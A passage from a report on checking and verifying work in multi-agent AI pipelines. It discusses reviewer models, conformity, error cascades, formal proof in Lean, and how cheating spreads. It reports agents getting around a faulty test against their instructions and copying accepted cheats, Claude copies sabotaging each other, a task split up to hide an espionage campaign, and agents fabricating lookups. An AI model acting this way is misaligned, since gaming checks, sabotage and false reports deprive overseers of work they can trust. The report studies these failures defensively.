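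Outside reviewers also raised some false alarms. Song attributed about 9% of their unmatched findings to the reviewer's training, and in most of those the reviewer wrongly claimed that a tool or feature did not exist. A company that pairs a new worker with an older reviewer should expect more of these errors.

Song, the study's only author, found serious problems in its records. Only transcriptions of the Claude reviews remain, without the raw output. In one run, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the program that wrote the result files, so Song excluded that run, along with 14 failed calls to other models. The 56.7% is the highest result from any combination of runs, and the lowest was 44.7%. For two Claude reviews, results ranged from 30.0% to 42.7%.

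In the first run, 20 of the 30 fresh Claude reviews were in English, but the matching program compared them with Korean descriptions. The program may have missed some correct findings, which would make pairs of Claude reviews look worse than they were. When Song repeated the comparison on public data from an older benchmark, the mixed pair's advantage was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero. Mixing models plausibly helps, but this experiment alone does not establish how much.

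### Showing the reviewer how the work was done

Worker agents often submit a description of their steps along with the result. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls this description a procedural trace. It may say that the worker compared several sources and verified each requirement, but it may not match what the worker did. People usually worry that a thorough-sounding trace will persuade the checker to pass bad work.

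Chen and colleagues tested this with 19 restaurant recommendations. In one, the user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville that was cheap and had good food and service. The checker saw the candidate restaurants, excerpts from real customer reviews, and a recommendation that either met every requirement or broke exactly one. It had to accept or reject the recommendation.

The recommendation and the evidence stayed the same while the trace varied. Some checkers saw no trace, and others saw a four-step summary or a longer account that covered each requirement. The most elaborate version added a claim that the worker had rechecked one requirement. Faulty recommendations broke that same requirement, so in those cases the claim was false. In half the trials, each excerpt also had a label naming the restaurant it described. Five models made 4,551 usable judgements.

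The checkers rejected at least 99% of the faulty recommendations at every level of trace detail, and nearly always named the requirement that the recommendation had broken. But without labels on the excerpts, the share of good recommendations they wrongly rejected rose from 39% with no trace to 60% with the most elaborate one. For Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, it rose from 58% to 96%. The two Claude models changed much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

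Chen and colleagues describe the change with signal detection theory, which separates a judge's ability to tell good from bad (d′) from its readiness to reject (c):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · (z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of faulty work that the checker rejects, F is its false-alarm rate, and z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. When the checker was shown the most elaborate trace instead of none, d′ rose only slightly, from 2.4 to 2.7, while c fell from −0.94 to −1.58, which means that the checker rejected work more readily. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. A company that saw only the accuracy figure might mistake the change for a loss of ability and pay for a more capable checker when it needed one with a different threshold.

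In about 60% of the false alarms without labels, the checker reported that it could not tell which restaurant an excerpt described. Adding labels eliminated these reports and cut Qwen3-Next's false-alarm rate under the most elaborate trace from 96% to 65%. The remaining false alarms seem to come partly from checkers that treated a requirement as broken because no excerpt confirmed it.

Whether a detailed trace is worthwhile depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. Suppose half of 1,000 recommendations are faulty. At the error rates in the trials without labels, showing a detailed trace instead of none would prevent about 7 misses and cause about 105 extra false alarms. The trace would be worthwhile only if a miss did at least about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm.

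The experiment could not test hidden errors because the checker always saw the excerpt that exposed the fault, so it could ignore the trace and still find the answer. The checker in the bus example had no such evidence because it never received the operator's report. If the research agent had added that it had double-checked the units, the checker would have had no other information about them. A false trace might do much more harm in that situation, and Chen and colleagues name concealed errors as the natural next test.

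They recommend labelling evidence with what it describes, and removing or shortening the trace for checkers that prove susceptible. Removing the trace should do little harm if the checker has the sources. If it doesn't, providing them is a better remedy than removing the trace.

### Critics with a veto

*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a financial-analysis product that its authors built at their company, Isotopes AI. A planning agent first writes down what a successful result must contain, and the user approves the plan. Other agents then write and run the code. Separate critics examine the code, the charts and the final output, and any of them can block the work and send it back. If the work keeps failing, the system turns to the user.

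The argument for this design is that an agent assigned to finish a task should not also decide whether it is finished. Setting the criteria beforehand makes it harder to lower the standard to fit what the worker produced. A veto prevents several less informed agents from outvoting a specialist's objection. The critics also use models from different vendors than the agents whose work they judge, which partly guards against groups of agents drifting towards agreement.

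In one case, the system had to match nine invoices with a company's expense records. The code critic noticed that the program had failed to extract some of the invoice numbers and kept sending it back until the fourth attempt succeeded. Without the critic, the program would have continued with blank fields and produced a result that looked normal.

The main evidence comes from 522 sessions with customers. In 130 sessions, the work passed every critic at the first attempt. In another 351, the critics sent work back and users did not reject the result. Users rejected the result in the remaining 41 sessions, or 7.9% of the total. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues therefore report a success rate of 92.1%, and describe this as reducing the error rate from 75% to 7.9%.

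Those two error rates measure different things. The 75% is the share of sessions in which the system needed more than a first pass, and nobody independently established that the rejected work was wrong. The 7.9% is the share of results that users rejected, so errors that users missed count as successes. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false alarms. They argue that a critic that wrongly rejects good work will eventually approve it, but the customer still pays for the extra attempts. If a critic as strict as Qwen3-Next had a veto, those attempts would be very expensive.

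They also multiply the share of sessions that needed intervention by the rates at which errors escaped each layer of critics, and note that the result matches the 7.9% they observed. It has to match because all the rates were calculated from the same 522 sessions, so the match is not evidence that the critics fail independently.

In the 392 sessions that needed more than one attempt, repeat attempts used 38.6% of the credits charged to customers. The 28% of these sessions that needed six or more extra attempts used 68% of the repeat credits, so limiting the number of attempts would save much of that money.

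Vijayaraghavan and colleagues compared a single agent with the full system on one reconciliation task with a known answer. The single agent was right in 6 of 10 trials, and the full system in 18 of 20. With so few trials, chance could account for the gap. The full system also differed from the single agent in much more than having critics. The researchers then asked the single agent to verify its work in five trials where it had been right, and it changed to a wrong answer in three. This is another example of harm from self-correction, but the test could not have shown a benefit because there were no wrong answers to correct.

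The design is sensible, and its strongest features are the criteria set in advance and the power to stop the work. We still don't know how many real errors the critics catch.

### Building a review step, and what it still misses

A team that can afford only one reviewer should choose it for ability over difference from the worker. If the team can afford a second, a strong model from another company is a reasonable choice, provided the two reviewers work separately and don't see each other's findings. Giving both of them labeled sources matters more than giving them the worker's account of how carefully it worked.

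Reviewers should report faults rather than silently rewrite the work. By Zhang's formula, this matters most when the worker is good, because a careless revision then has more right answers to spoil. If reviewers have to cite a line of code or a passage in a source for each finding, someone can test the finding before anything changes.

Even a group of reviewers can overlook missing information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by altering the text and others by deleting necessary information. The best system found 71 and the worst 30. Together the systems found 93, while running the same model again found nothing new. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. One deletion removed a paper's statement that it reported all the measures taken, and no reviewer asked about it. A checklist of what a complete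 output must contain might help, because it gives the reviewer specific items to look for. The risk of omissions is also a good reason to let at least one reviewer see the original request.

More reviewers also mean more comments to sort through. The 11 systems in Litvak's comparison made over 3,600 comments on the ten papers. Many of these comments must have been duplicates, and Litvak did not measure how many were wrong. In Song's experiment, fewer than a third of GPT-5.4's findings matched a planted error, although some of the others may have been real errors that Song had not planted.

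The share of errors that still gets through varies widely. Song's best pair missed 43% of the planted errors, Litvak's best single system missed 29%, and all of Litvak's systems together missed 7%. The two experiments used different models and errors of different difficulty, and stronger models are available now, so these figures won't transfer directly to another pipeline. A team can measure its own miss rate by planting errors in work it has already verified, and can count false alarms by including some correct pieces.

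## How errors and bad habits pass from one agent to another

Agents in a pipeline usually read each other's work, which lets errors and bad habits spread. In a cascade, later agents build on a false premise, so their outputs seem to confirm it even though none of them has new evidence. Conformity occurs when an agent gives up a correct answer because the others disagree with it. Imitation occurs when an agent copies behavior it has seen the system accept.

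For this reason, Reid and colleagues warn that a collection of safe agents is not necessarily safe as a group. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a case in which three copies of the same Claude model each had to move one program to a different programming language, at first without knowing about the others. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage each other's work and lock each other out of the machine. Each instruction would have been harmless alone, so testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed the problem.

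People can also hide a harmful task by splitting it into parts that look harmless. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a hacking group that had Claude split an espionage campaign this way and then had other Claude agents carry out the pieces. A checker that sees one piece at a time has little chance of recognising the campaign.

### A group that worked well

Anthropic also gave 45 agents a computer each, a shared forum and the same instruction to look for security flaws in 15 open-source programs. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. Using Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws. Independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code found 21, and only 12 flaws were on both lists.

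The totals overstate the group's advantage because it used 27 million tokens, while the independent agents used 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found were also outside the core code, and the independent agents had been told to look inside it. Within the core code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. They still found few of the same flaws, which is a good reason to use both.

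The 266 flaws are those that the arbiter, an agent, accepted in its final ruling. Anthropic does not report the arbiter's error rate, but if it wrongly accepted one in twenty of them, about 13 would not be real or new.

The agents in this search didn't depend on each other's findings, so one could miss a flaw without affecting the others. Errors spread much more easily when one agent builds on another's output.

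### How a false premise gains support

In the bus example, the notes, the draft, the checker's verdict and the final summary all supported the same electricity cost. All four relied on one misread table, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) defines an agent as having adopted a false claim once its own output relies on the claim, rather than merely repeating it. The group reaches a false consensus when adoption passes a set threshold and stays above it for several rounds. The summary that the planner read relied on the error, so it counts as adoption even though it mentioned neither miles nor kilometres.

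An error also becomes harder to spot once other agents adopt it. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a pipeline in which a researcher agent took figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer drafted a report and a reviewer checked it for consistency. Only the researcher saw the filings. Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong figures in the researcher's notes and asked GPT-4o, which had no access to the filings either, to flag suspicious claims at each stage. It caught 72% of the errors in the notes, 60% after the analyst, 53% after the writer and 51% in the final report.

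In one illustration, a company's costs of $63.1 billion are recorded in the notes as $71.2 billion. The analyst reports a rise of 8.3%, and the writer attributes it to supply problems. The reviewer then sees the wrong number with an explanation attached and approves the reasoning, which is sound.

Singh and Pawar also had a simple program compare the figures with the correct values. When the program ran after each agent's handoff and passed on corrections, 16% of the planted errors remained in the final report. When it ran only at the end, 58% remained. This comparison favors the handoff checks, because the final check had no way to correct the errors it found. A pipeline that sent faulty reports back to the researcher would probably do much better.

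The first of the three checks, between researcher and analyst, caught 75% of the errors, and all three together caught 77%. If a team can compare the work with the sources only once, the comparison is therefore best made where facts enter the pipeline. In about a third of the cases caught, however, the wrong figure disappeared but the later agents did not use the correct one, which left a gap in the report.

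### When the right answer is in the minority

In Solomon Asch's psychology experiments in the 1950s, people often went along with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, using questions with one right answer. When seven other participants all gave the same wrong answer, the models switched from their own answer to that one 13.3% of the time, and 6.7% of the time when they reasoned step by step.

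In Asch's work, a single ally who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Allies reduced the models' conformity much less, and their effect depended on group labels, such as which model family each participant belonged to. When the wrong majority came from the model's own group, an ally from that group made almost no difference, and an ally from another group raised conformity from 16.7% to 21.4%. A correct objection from another company's checker could therefore make a model more likely to agree with a wrong majority. Reasoning removed most of these effects. A team could also try hiding which model wrote each message.

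Newer models conform too, but only to answers they find plausible. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) had six current models choose the missing word in ten sentences. Each model answered every question 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that ten other participants had all picked a different word. When the participants' word was one the model sometimes produced alone, the model chose it 49 percentage points more often on average. The increase was 30 points for a word the model had never produced but which gave the sentence nearly the same meaning, and zero for a word that gave it a very different meaning. Five other participants had almost as much influence as ten.

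These sentences often have more than one reasonable answer, so giving way wasn't necessarily a mistake. But the pattern suggests that groups of agents are most at risk from errors that look ordinary, such as the electricity bill in the bus example.

Agents also tend to agree too soon. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares 3,211 failed debates between open-weight models with 500 successful ones. Reasoning errors were equally common in both (35%), but premature consensus occurred in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones. The category is partly circular, because an agreement looks more premature when the answer turns out to be wrong. Still, many of these problems began in the second round, when the agents first saw each other's answers.

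Increasing the group from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and the larger groups lost correct minority answers more often. Letting the agents look up evidence helped far more, cutting the failure rate from 75% to 36% on two sets of questions that required combining several facts.

### When nobody mentions the decisive fact

A group can also go wrong because the members who hold the important facts don't bring them up. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The evidence given to all four agents favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts that the others lacked, and these private facts showed that the other option was better.

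Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose the better option in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups of the other models did so in 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected from choosing at random. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could handle the reasoning.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) found a similar gap with 15 older models and 65 tasks. Groups were right 30% of the time, while single agents with all the facts were right 81% of the time. In one task, the agents choose between three destinations, one of them across a bridge. One agent knows that the river level is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The agents can rule out the bridge only by combining these two facts.

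The main problem was that agents did not share what they knew. When each had to state all its information in its first message, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups rose from 4% to 93%. It rose to 80% under a lighter rule, which required each agent to offer one or two relevant facts and a reason to doubt the leading option, and then summarise the evidence before voting. Discussion helped larger groups less, adding 35 percentage points to the accuracy of groups of three but less than one point to that of groups of seven.

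### Why more suspicion is not enough

Being more suspicious of what other agents say helps in some situations, including one that Anthropic tested. A listener agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using overlapping reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable, but sooner or later a lie would contradict the honest reports. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still made about 85% of its decisions correctly, while the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%.

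A listener could do well on this test by ignoring any scout that contradicted the others. The same rule would have failed badly in the groups with private facts, where the agent with the unusual information was the one to believe. Making agents more trusting in every situation, or less trusting, therefore reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

When Li and colleagues told one agent in a group of four to disagree, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23% to 49%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 89% to 31%.

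An agent weighing a lone objection needs to ask whether the others were in a position to know. If two scouts looked at the same road and contradict a third, that counts against the third. But if only one agent has read a document, agreement among the others is not evidence of what it contains. Suppose another agent in the bus pipeline had objected that the table's column was headed "kWh/km". The writer and the checker could not have refuted this because they had seen only the notes, and the sensible response would have been to open the operator's report.

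Human institutions routinely make such distinctions. Anthropic points out that courts discount testimony from people with something to gain but protect a lone witness. Agents mostly lack such arrangements and usually have no reputation to lose.

### How cheating spreads once the system accepts it

Agents can also pick up misconduct from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem in which one automatic test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade getting around the test. An honest agent could submit work that failed or report the problem. An agent counted as cheating if it broke the rules to make the test pass.

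Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' submissions that showed whether the system had accepted each one. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Even without a cheat planted by the experimenter, 33% of team members cheated in the opening round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions describing how the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Thirty of 68 agents working alone cheated when given that sentence, but only 4 of 68 team members with an empty record cheated when it was left out. An accurate description of the check was apparently enough to make many agents try to pass the check rather than do the task.

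Rejecting a cheat did little to stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, and 68% still copied it when told in an added line that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the record, almost all marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that saw one then cheated.

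Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as a kind of permission, which would explain why the label matters so much. But agents can also learn from the record a method that passes a test that every honest solution fails, and they can copy it whatever its label. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might therefore help, although Vaid did not test this.

Warnings helped most when they came early. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not show whether the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 82% when the record showed that it had.

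The habit sometimes carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty. The rate was 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. It was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so starting a new session between tasks seems to be an easy precaution.

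Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no submission carried a label. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Warnings from honest agents held it to 12%. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Apart from the planted cheater, the experimenter did not control which agents had cheating neighbours, so this gap is weaker evidence than the experiments that changed only a label. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, which suggests the spread depends heavily on the task.

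All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results can't show how often cheating spreads between agents in companies' pipelines. At least one real case looks similar. Anderson reports that OpenAI's agents cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

Agents do not copy everything they read. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a coding team an ideology and the task of spreading it. Harmful ideologies spread less readily than benign ones, and a short warning in the other agents' instructions made those agents almost immune. An agent has little reason to adopt a belief unrelated to its work, but copying an accepted solution helps it finish. A warning about strange ideas may therefore do little against a bad practice that looks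 like normal work.

### How often failures come down to verification

The best-known taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems is MAST, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2025. It covers models from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families, all now well out of date. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives its figures as 44.2% of failures from the design of the system, 32.3% from misalignment between agents (such as going ahead without asking for clarification) and 23.5% from problems with verification. The verification problems include checks that wrongly passed an output (9.1% of all failures) and checks that were missing or incomplete (8.2%).

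Better verification could prevent more than 23.5% of failures, because a good final check would also catch many errors that began with the design or a misunderstanding. It could prevent fewer if the errors that now get through are especially hard to detect.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* applied the taxonomy to newer models. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. Some of the gap between failed and successful runs is inevitable, since a wrong result counts as a failure only if no check stopped it. The 50% is more worrying, because many runs succeeded despite faulty verification. A team that looked only at its success rate would not notice that its checks were bad until the work got worse.

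### Do better models solve the problem?

The strongest models do better on several of these tests. Mythos 5 clearly did best in the groups with private facts, and newer Claude models generally coped better with the lying scout. In the conflict over programming languages, 98% of Mythos 5's 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement.

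But Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well its groups did. Versions of GPT-5 were hardly better in groups than the smaller and older GPT-4.1 Mini. All six models that Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested also conformed. When ten others chose a word that the model itself sometimes used, the model chose it more often, with increases ranging from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

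Models differed most in Vaid's experiments on cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. Three OpenAI models behaved very differently:

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in view | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |

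Luna's starting rate was much higher here than in the earlier team experiment, so the exact percentages depend on the setup. GPT-4.1 is by far the oldest of the three models, but it cheated less than Luna in every column.

The ranking of models may not hold elsewhere. According to Vaid, another study, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The study also found that small open-weight models could lead stronger closed models to cheat. A team that puts its best model in charge of several cheaper ones therefore can't assume that the best model's good conduct will spread to the others.

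Even current models rarely check another agent's claims against the evidence. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations. The agents ran on models such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. They sometimes repeated a calculation, but no agent in any run returned to a source on its own initiative to test another agent's factual claim.

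In one case, an agent reported that it had no web access because its browser tool was switched off, although it could have fetched pages by another route. The other agents believed it, and no agent tried again. In another case, the lead agent wrote that four separate outlets agreed, but it had seen only the text another agent quoted to it.

In many of the scenarios, each agent had documents that the others could not open, so the agents could not check some claims directly. Even a very capable model may not consult a source it can open unless prompted, so a team that wants this check should make it a required step in the pipeline.

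## Checks that do not depend on a model's judgement

An external check is a test whose result does not depend on a model's judgement, such as running a program or comparing the sum of a stack of invoices with the bank statement. A second model may pass a false claim because it has the same gap in its knowledge as the worker, or because the worker's explanation is persuasive. Neither problem affects the result of running the worker's code on an input whose right answer is known. External checks also miss errors, mostly because nobody designed them to cover the part of the work that was wrong.

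Meiklejohn argues more broadly that the more a check differs in form from the work, the more it catches. The coding tool Cursor, for example, writes the code for a screen, starts the application, takes a screenshot and compares it with the request. The same agent does all of this, but a misplaced button is much easier to spot in a picture than in code. An agent can still make the same mistake twice this way, contrary to Meiklejohn's claim, because if it misunderstood the request, the screenshot will match its misunderstanding. A model also judges the picture, so the check is only partly external.

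### What ordinary checks would have caught

In the bus example, the operator's table gave energy use as 1.4 kWh per kilometre, but the research agent recorded it as 1.4 kWh per mile. Four common checks would have had quite different chances of catching this error.

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected value. If the expected value is right, a pass guarantees only that the program works on that input. In Ron, Baudry and Monperrus's experiment with coding agents, many programs passed every acceptance test but failed later. In the bus example, tests of the multiplication would have passed because the multiplication was correct.

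Type checkers reject programs that combine incompatible kinds of value, such as a number and a piece of text. Some can also track units, and would reject a calculation that multiplies kWh per kilometre by miles. Unlike a test, a type checker covers every line, including lines that rarely run. But it relies on the labels it receives. The research agent had already labelled the figure "per mile", so the calculation was consistent and would have passed. Rule checkers also cover every case, but they catch only what the rule describes. A payment system that blocks every transfer above $10,000 without a second signature will still let through two transfers of $6,000.

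A program can also look up a cited source. For example, it can open the operator's report, search for "1.4" and return the row with its column heading. This exposes invented documents and misquoted numbers, but a source can contain the figure without supporting the claim. The operator's report does contain 1.4, so a program that searched only for the number would have approved the budget. Comparing the units as well would have caught the error. When the claim is in words, such as "the operator found electric buses cheaper to run", a person or a model has to decide whether the passage supports it. If a model decides, one agent is again checking another's work, although with much better evidence.

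The last of the four checks is to reconcile totals by calculating the same quantity in two ways and comparing the results. Suppose the operator also reports that its buses used 7 million kWh over 5 million kilometres. That distance is about 3.1 million miles, and at 1.4 kWh per mile the buses would have used only 4.35 million kWh. The mismatch shows that there is an error but doesn't identify it. Matching totals are weaker evidence, because two errors can cancel out, both totals can come from the same bad record, and an item missing from both causes no mismatch.

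### Formal proof

Mathematics has the strongest external check. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs so precisely that its kernel, the part that checks proofs, can verify every step. If a proof passes, the statement follows from the axioms in every case it covers, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody chose. This guarantee depends on the kernel being sound, and Lean has had at least one bug that undermined it.

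In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents spent 11 days using Lean to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. According to Anthropic, the proof has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems.

The agents did nearly all the mathematical writing. They worked through Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng, now at Anthropic, designed with collaborators at Columbia University. The platform keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. Any agent could split a statement into parts, and other agents could look up which parts were ready to prove. Lean checked the proofs. Peng's only mathematical input was occasional instructions about priorities, such as which theorem to finish soon. A comparison program then confirmed that the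 final statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main community library. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* adds that the proof contains no placeholders for missing steps and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Lean could not prevent this, since it checks proofs and does not choose what to prove next. The failed attempts still supplied about 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate. A theorem that Lean has accepted stays proved, however badly organised the agents that wrote it were. Later agents therefore did not have to trust earlier ones, as they did in the pipelines where a false premise spread from agent to agent.

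*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second run with 1,000 agents (one lead and 999 helpers). This time no researcher steered the work and the agents did not have Prove2Me. They finished in 28.7 hours. People contributed almost entirely at the start, when they supplied 60 statements to prove, the definitions those statements use, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas from the earlier project. A grader then checked each proof an agent submitted to the shared version.

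The classification of finite simple groups was an even larger job. Groups describe symmetry mathematically, and the classification lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean. The agents started from a blueprint of the argument, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues have published alongside the code in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Their project page credits 31 people, so people were heavily involved.

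The work exposed many errors in the published proof. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy. The most serious concerned the unbalanced group theorem, which the classification needs. Cook explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) that the theorem's 1986 proof depends on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is still true, and Axiom proved it in a different way. Experts had relied on the flawed proof for forty years, which is good evidence that a formal check can catch errors that careful human readers miss.

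### What a person still has to read

Lean has checked the steps of the Fermat proof, so nobody has to read through them. Doing so would take about 450 working days at one line per second, eight hours a day. But Lean can't check whether the final statement is the one people meant to prove.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who reviewed the Fermat proof, explains the problem in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right, and that Lean accepts as a well-formed statement, but that is false. It allows a, b and c to be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

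This mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. If an agent wrote a version that covered only n = 4, a case Fermat proved, Lean would accept a correct proof of it, and a careless reader might conclude that the whole theorem had been checked.

A competent reader can check the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in a minute. The statement of the classification is much harder to check because it relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of these groups carefully, and he considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable if the worry is that a faulty definition left a real group off the list, because the theorem would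 then be false and the agents could not have proved it. But the proof would not rule out a definition so loose that it let in extra groups, because that would make the theorem easier to prove.

Some formal work has no single statement to confirm. *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, from Axiom, describes a translation of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry into about 16 million lines. The translation is valuable because other people can reuse its thousands of definitions and results, but a wrong definition could affect every proof that builds on it. Each item links back to the original text, so mathematicians can at least compare the items they need. A team at Tsinghua University treats fidelity to the source text as a separate technical problem. Its system pauses and asks a person about anything doubtful, according to the Chinese news site ScienceNet (2026).

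Mass production makes these comparisons harder to keep up with. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers at once. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer noted in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Buzzard later found that in about 38 of the 290 cases with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the files covered the main theorems, and Buzzard has no reason to think that the remaining comparisons will fail. None of the three papers that OpenAI had withdrawn by then had Lean code, which fits the view that formal proof helps, but three papers are too few to show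 it.

A website called Left to Solve invites people to have their agents work on any of 45,232 open problems, and press coverage in December credited it with 2,616 solutions. The critical blog Number 10, in *SP-03* (2026), objects that thousands of the machine-accepted submissions need further review and that many have already turned out to address the wrong question. It doesn't say how many did, so it is hard to tell how common the problem is.

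### Code that passes its tests and is still wrong

Tests also need someone to decide what counts as right, and in many pipelines that is the worker. On the OpenAI team that required no human review, Codex wrote the tests as well as the code. Suppose the bus planner asks for a small program that converts energy use per kilometre into energy use per mile, and an agent writes this, with two tests:

```
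def kwh_per_mile(kwh_per_km):
    return kwh_per_km / 1.609

assert round(kwh_per_mile(1.609), 2) == 1.00
assert kwh_per_mile(0) == 0
```

Both tests pass. They run every line of the function, so a tool that measures test coverage would report 100%. But the program divides by 1.609 when it should multiply. A mile is longer than a kilometre, so a bus uses more energy per mile. The program turns 1.4 kWh per kilometre into 0.87 kWh per mile, which would put the annual electricity bill at about $261,000 instead of the correct $676,000.

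The agent based the expected value in the first test on the same misunderstanding as the code, so the test shows only that the agent was consistent. The second test would pass with either formula. Adding fifty more tests like these would not expose the misunderstanding.

A useful test needs an expected value that doesn't come from the formula being tested. It could come from a manufacturer's data sheet that lists the same bus's energy use in both units, or from the fact that 100 miles and 160.9 kilometres are the same distance and must take the same energy. At 1.4 kWh per kilometre, that distance takes 225 kWh, while the faulty program implies 87 kWh. A units checker would also reject the program's division.

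A different agent that writes the tests from the request, without seeing the code, can't copy the worker's mistake, but it can still make the same mistake independently. In the coding-agent experiment, this happened when most of the faulty programs used the wrong circle. The worker should also be unable to change the tests, because agents in Vaid's experiments readily got around a test that blocked them.

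### Where errors enter in long runs

Teams also have to decide where to put checks in a pipeline. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed multi-agent runs, mostly on questions that required web research or calculation. For each run, they looked for the earliest error that led to the failure, any evidence against it, and the controls that could have caught it.

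Across most of the runs, the median point at which the error entered was 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible much later. In 42% of all 95 runs, an agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as a fact, a lookup it never performed, or a placeholder where a tool needed a real value. A final check would therefore come after other agents had built on many of these errors.

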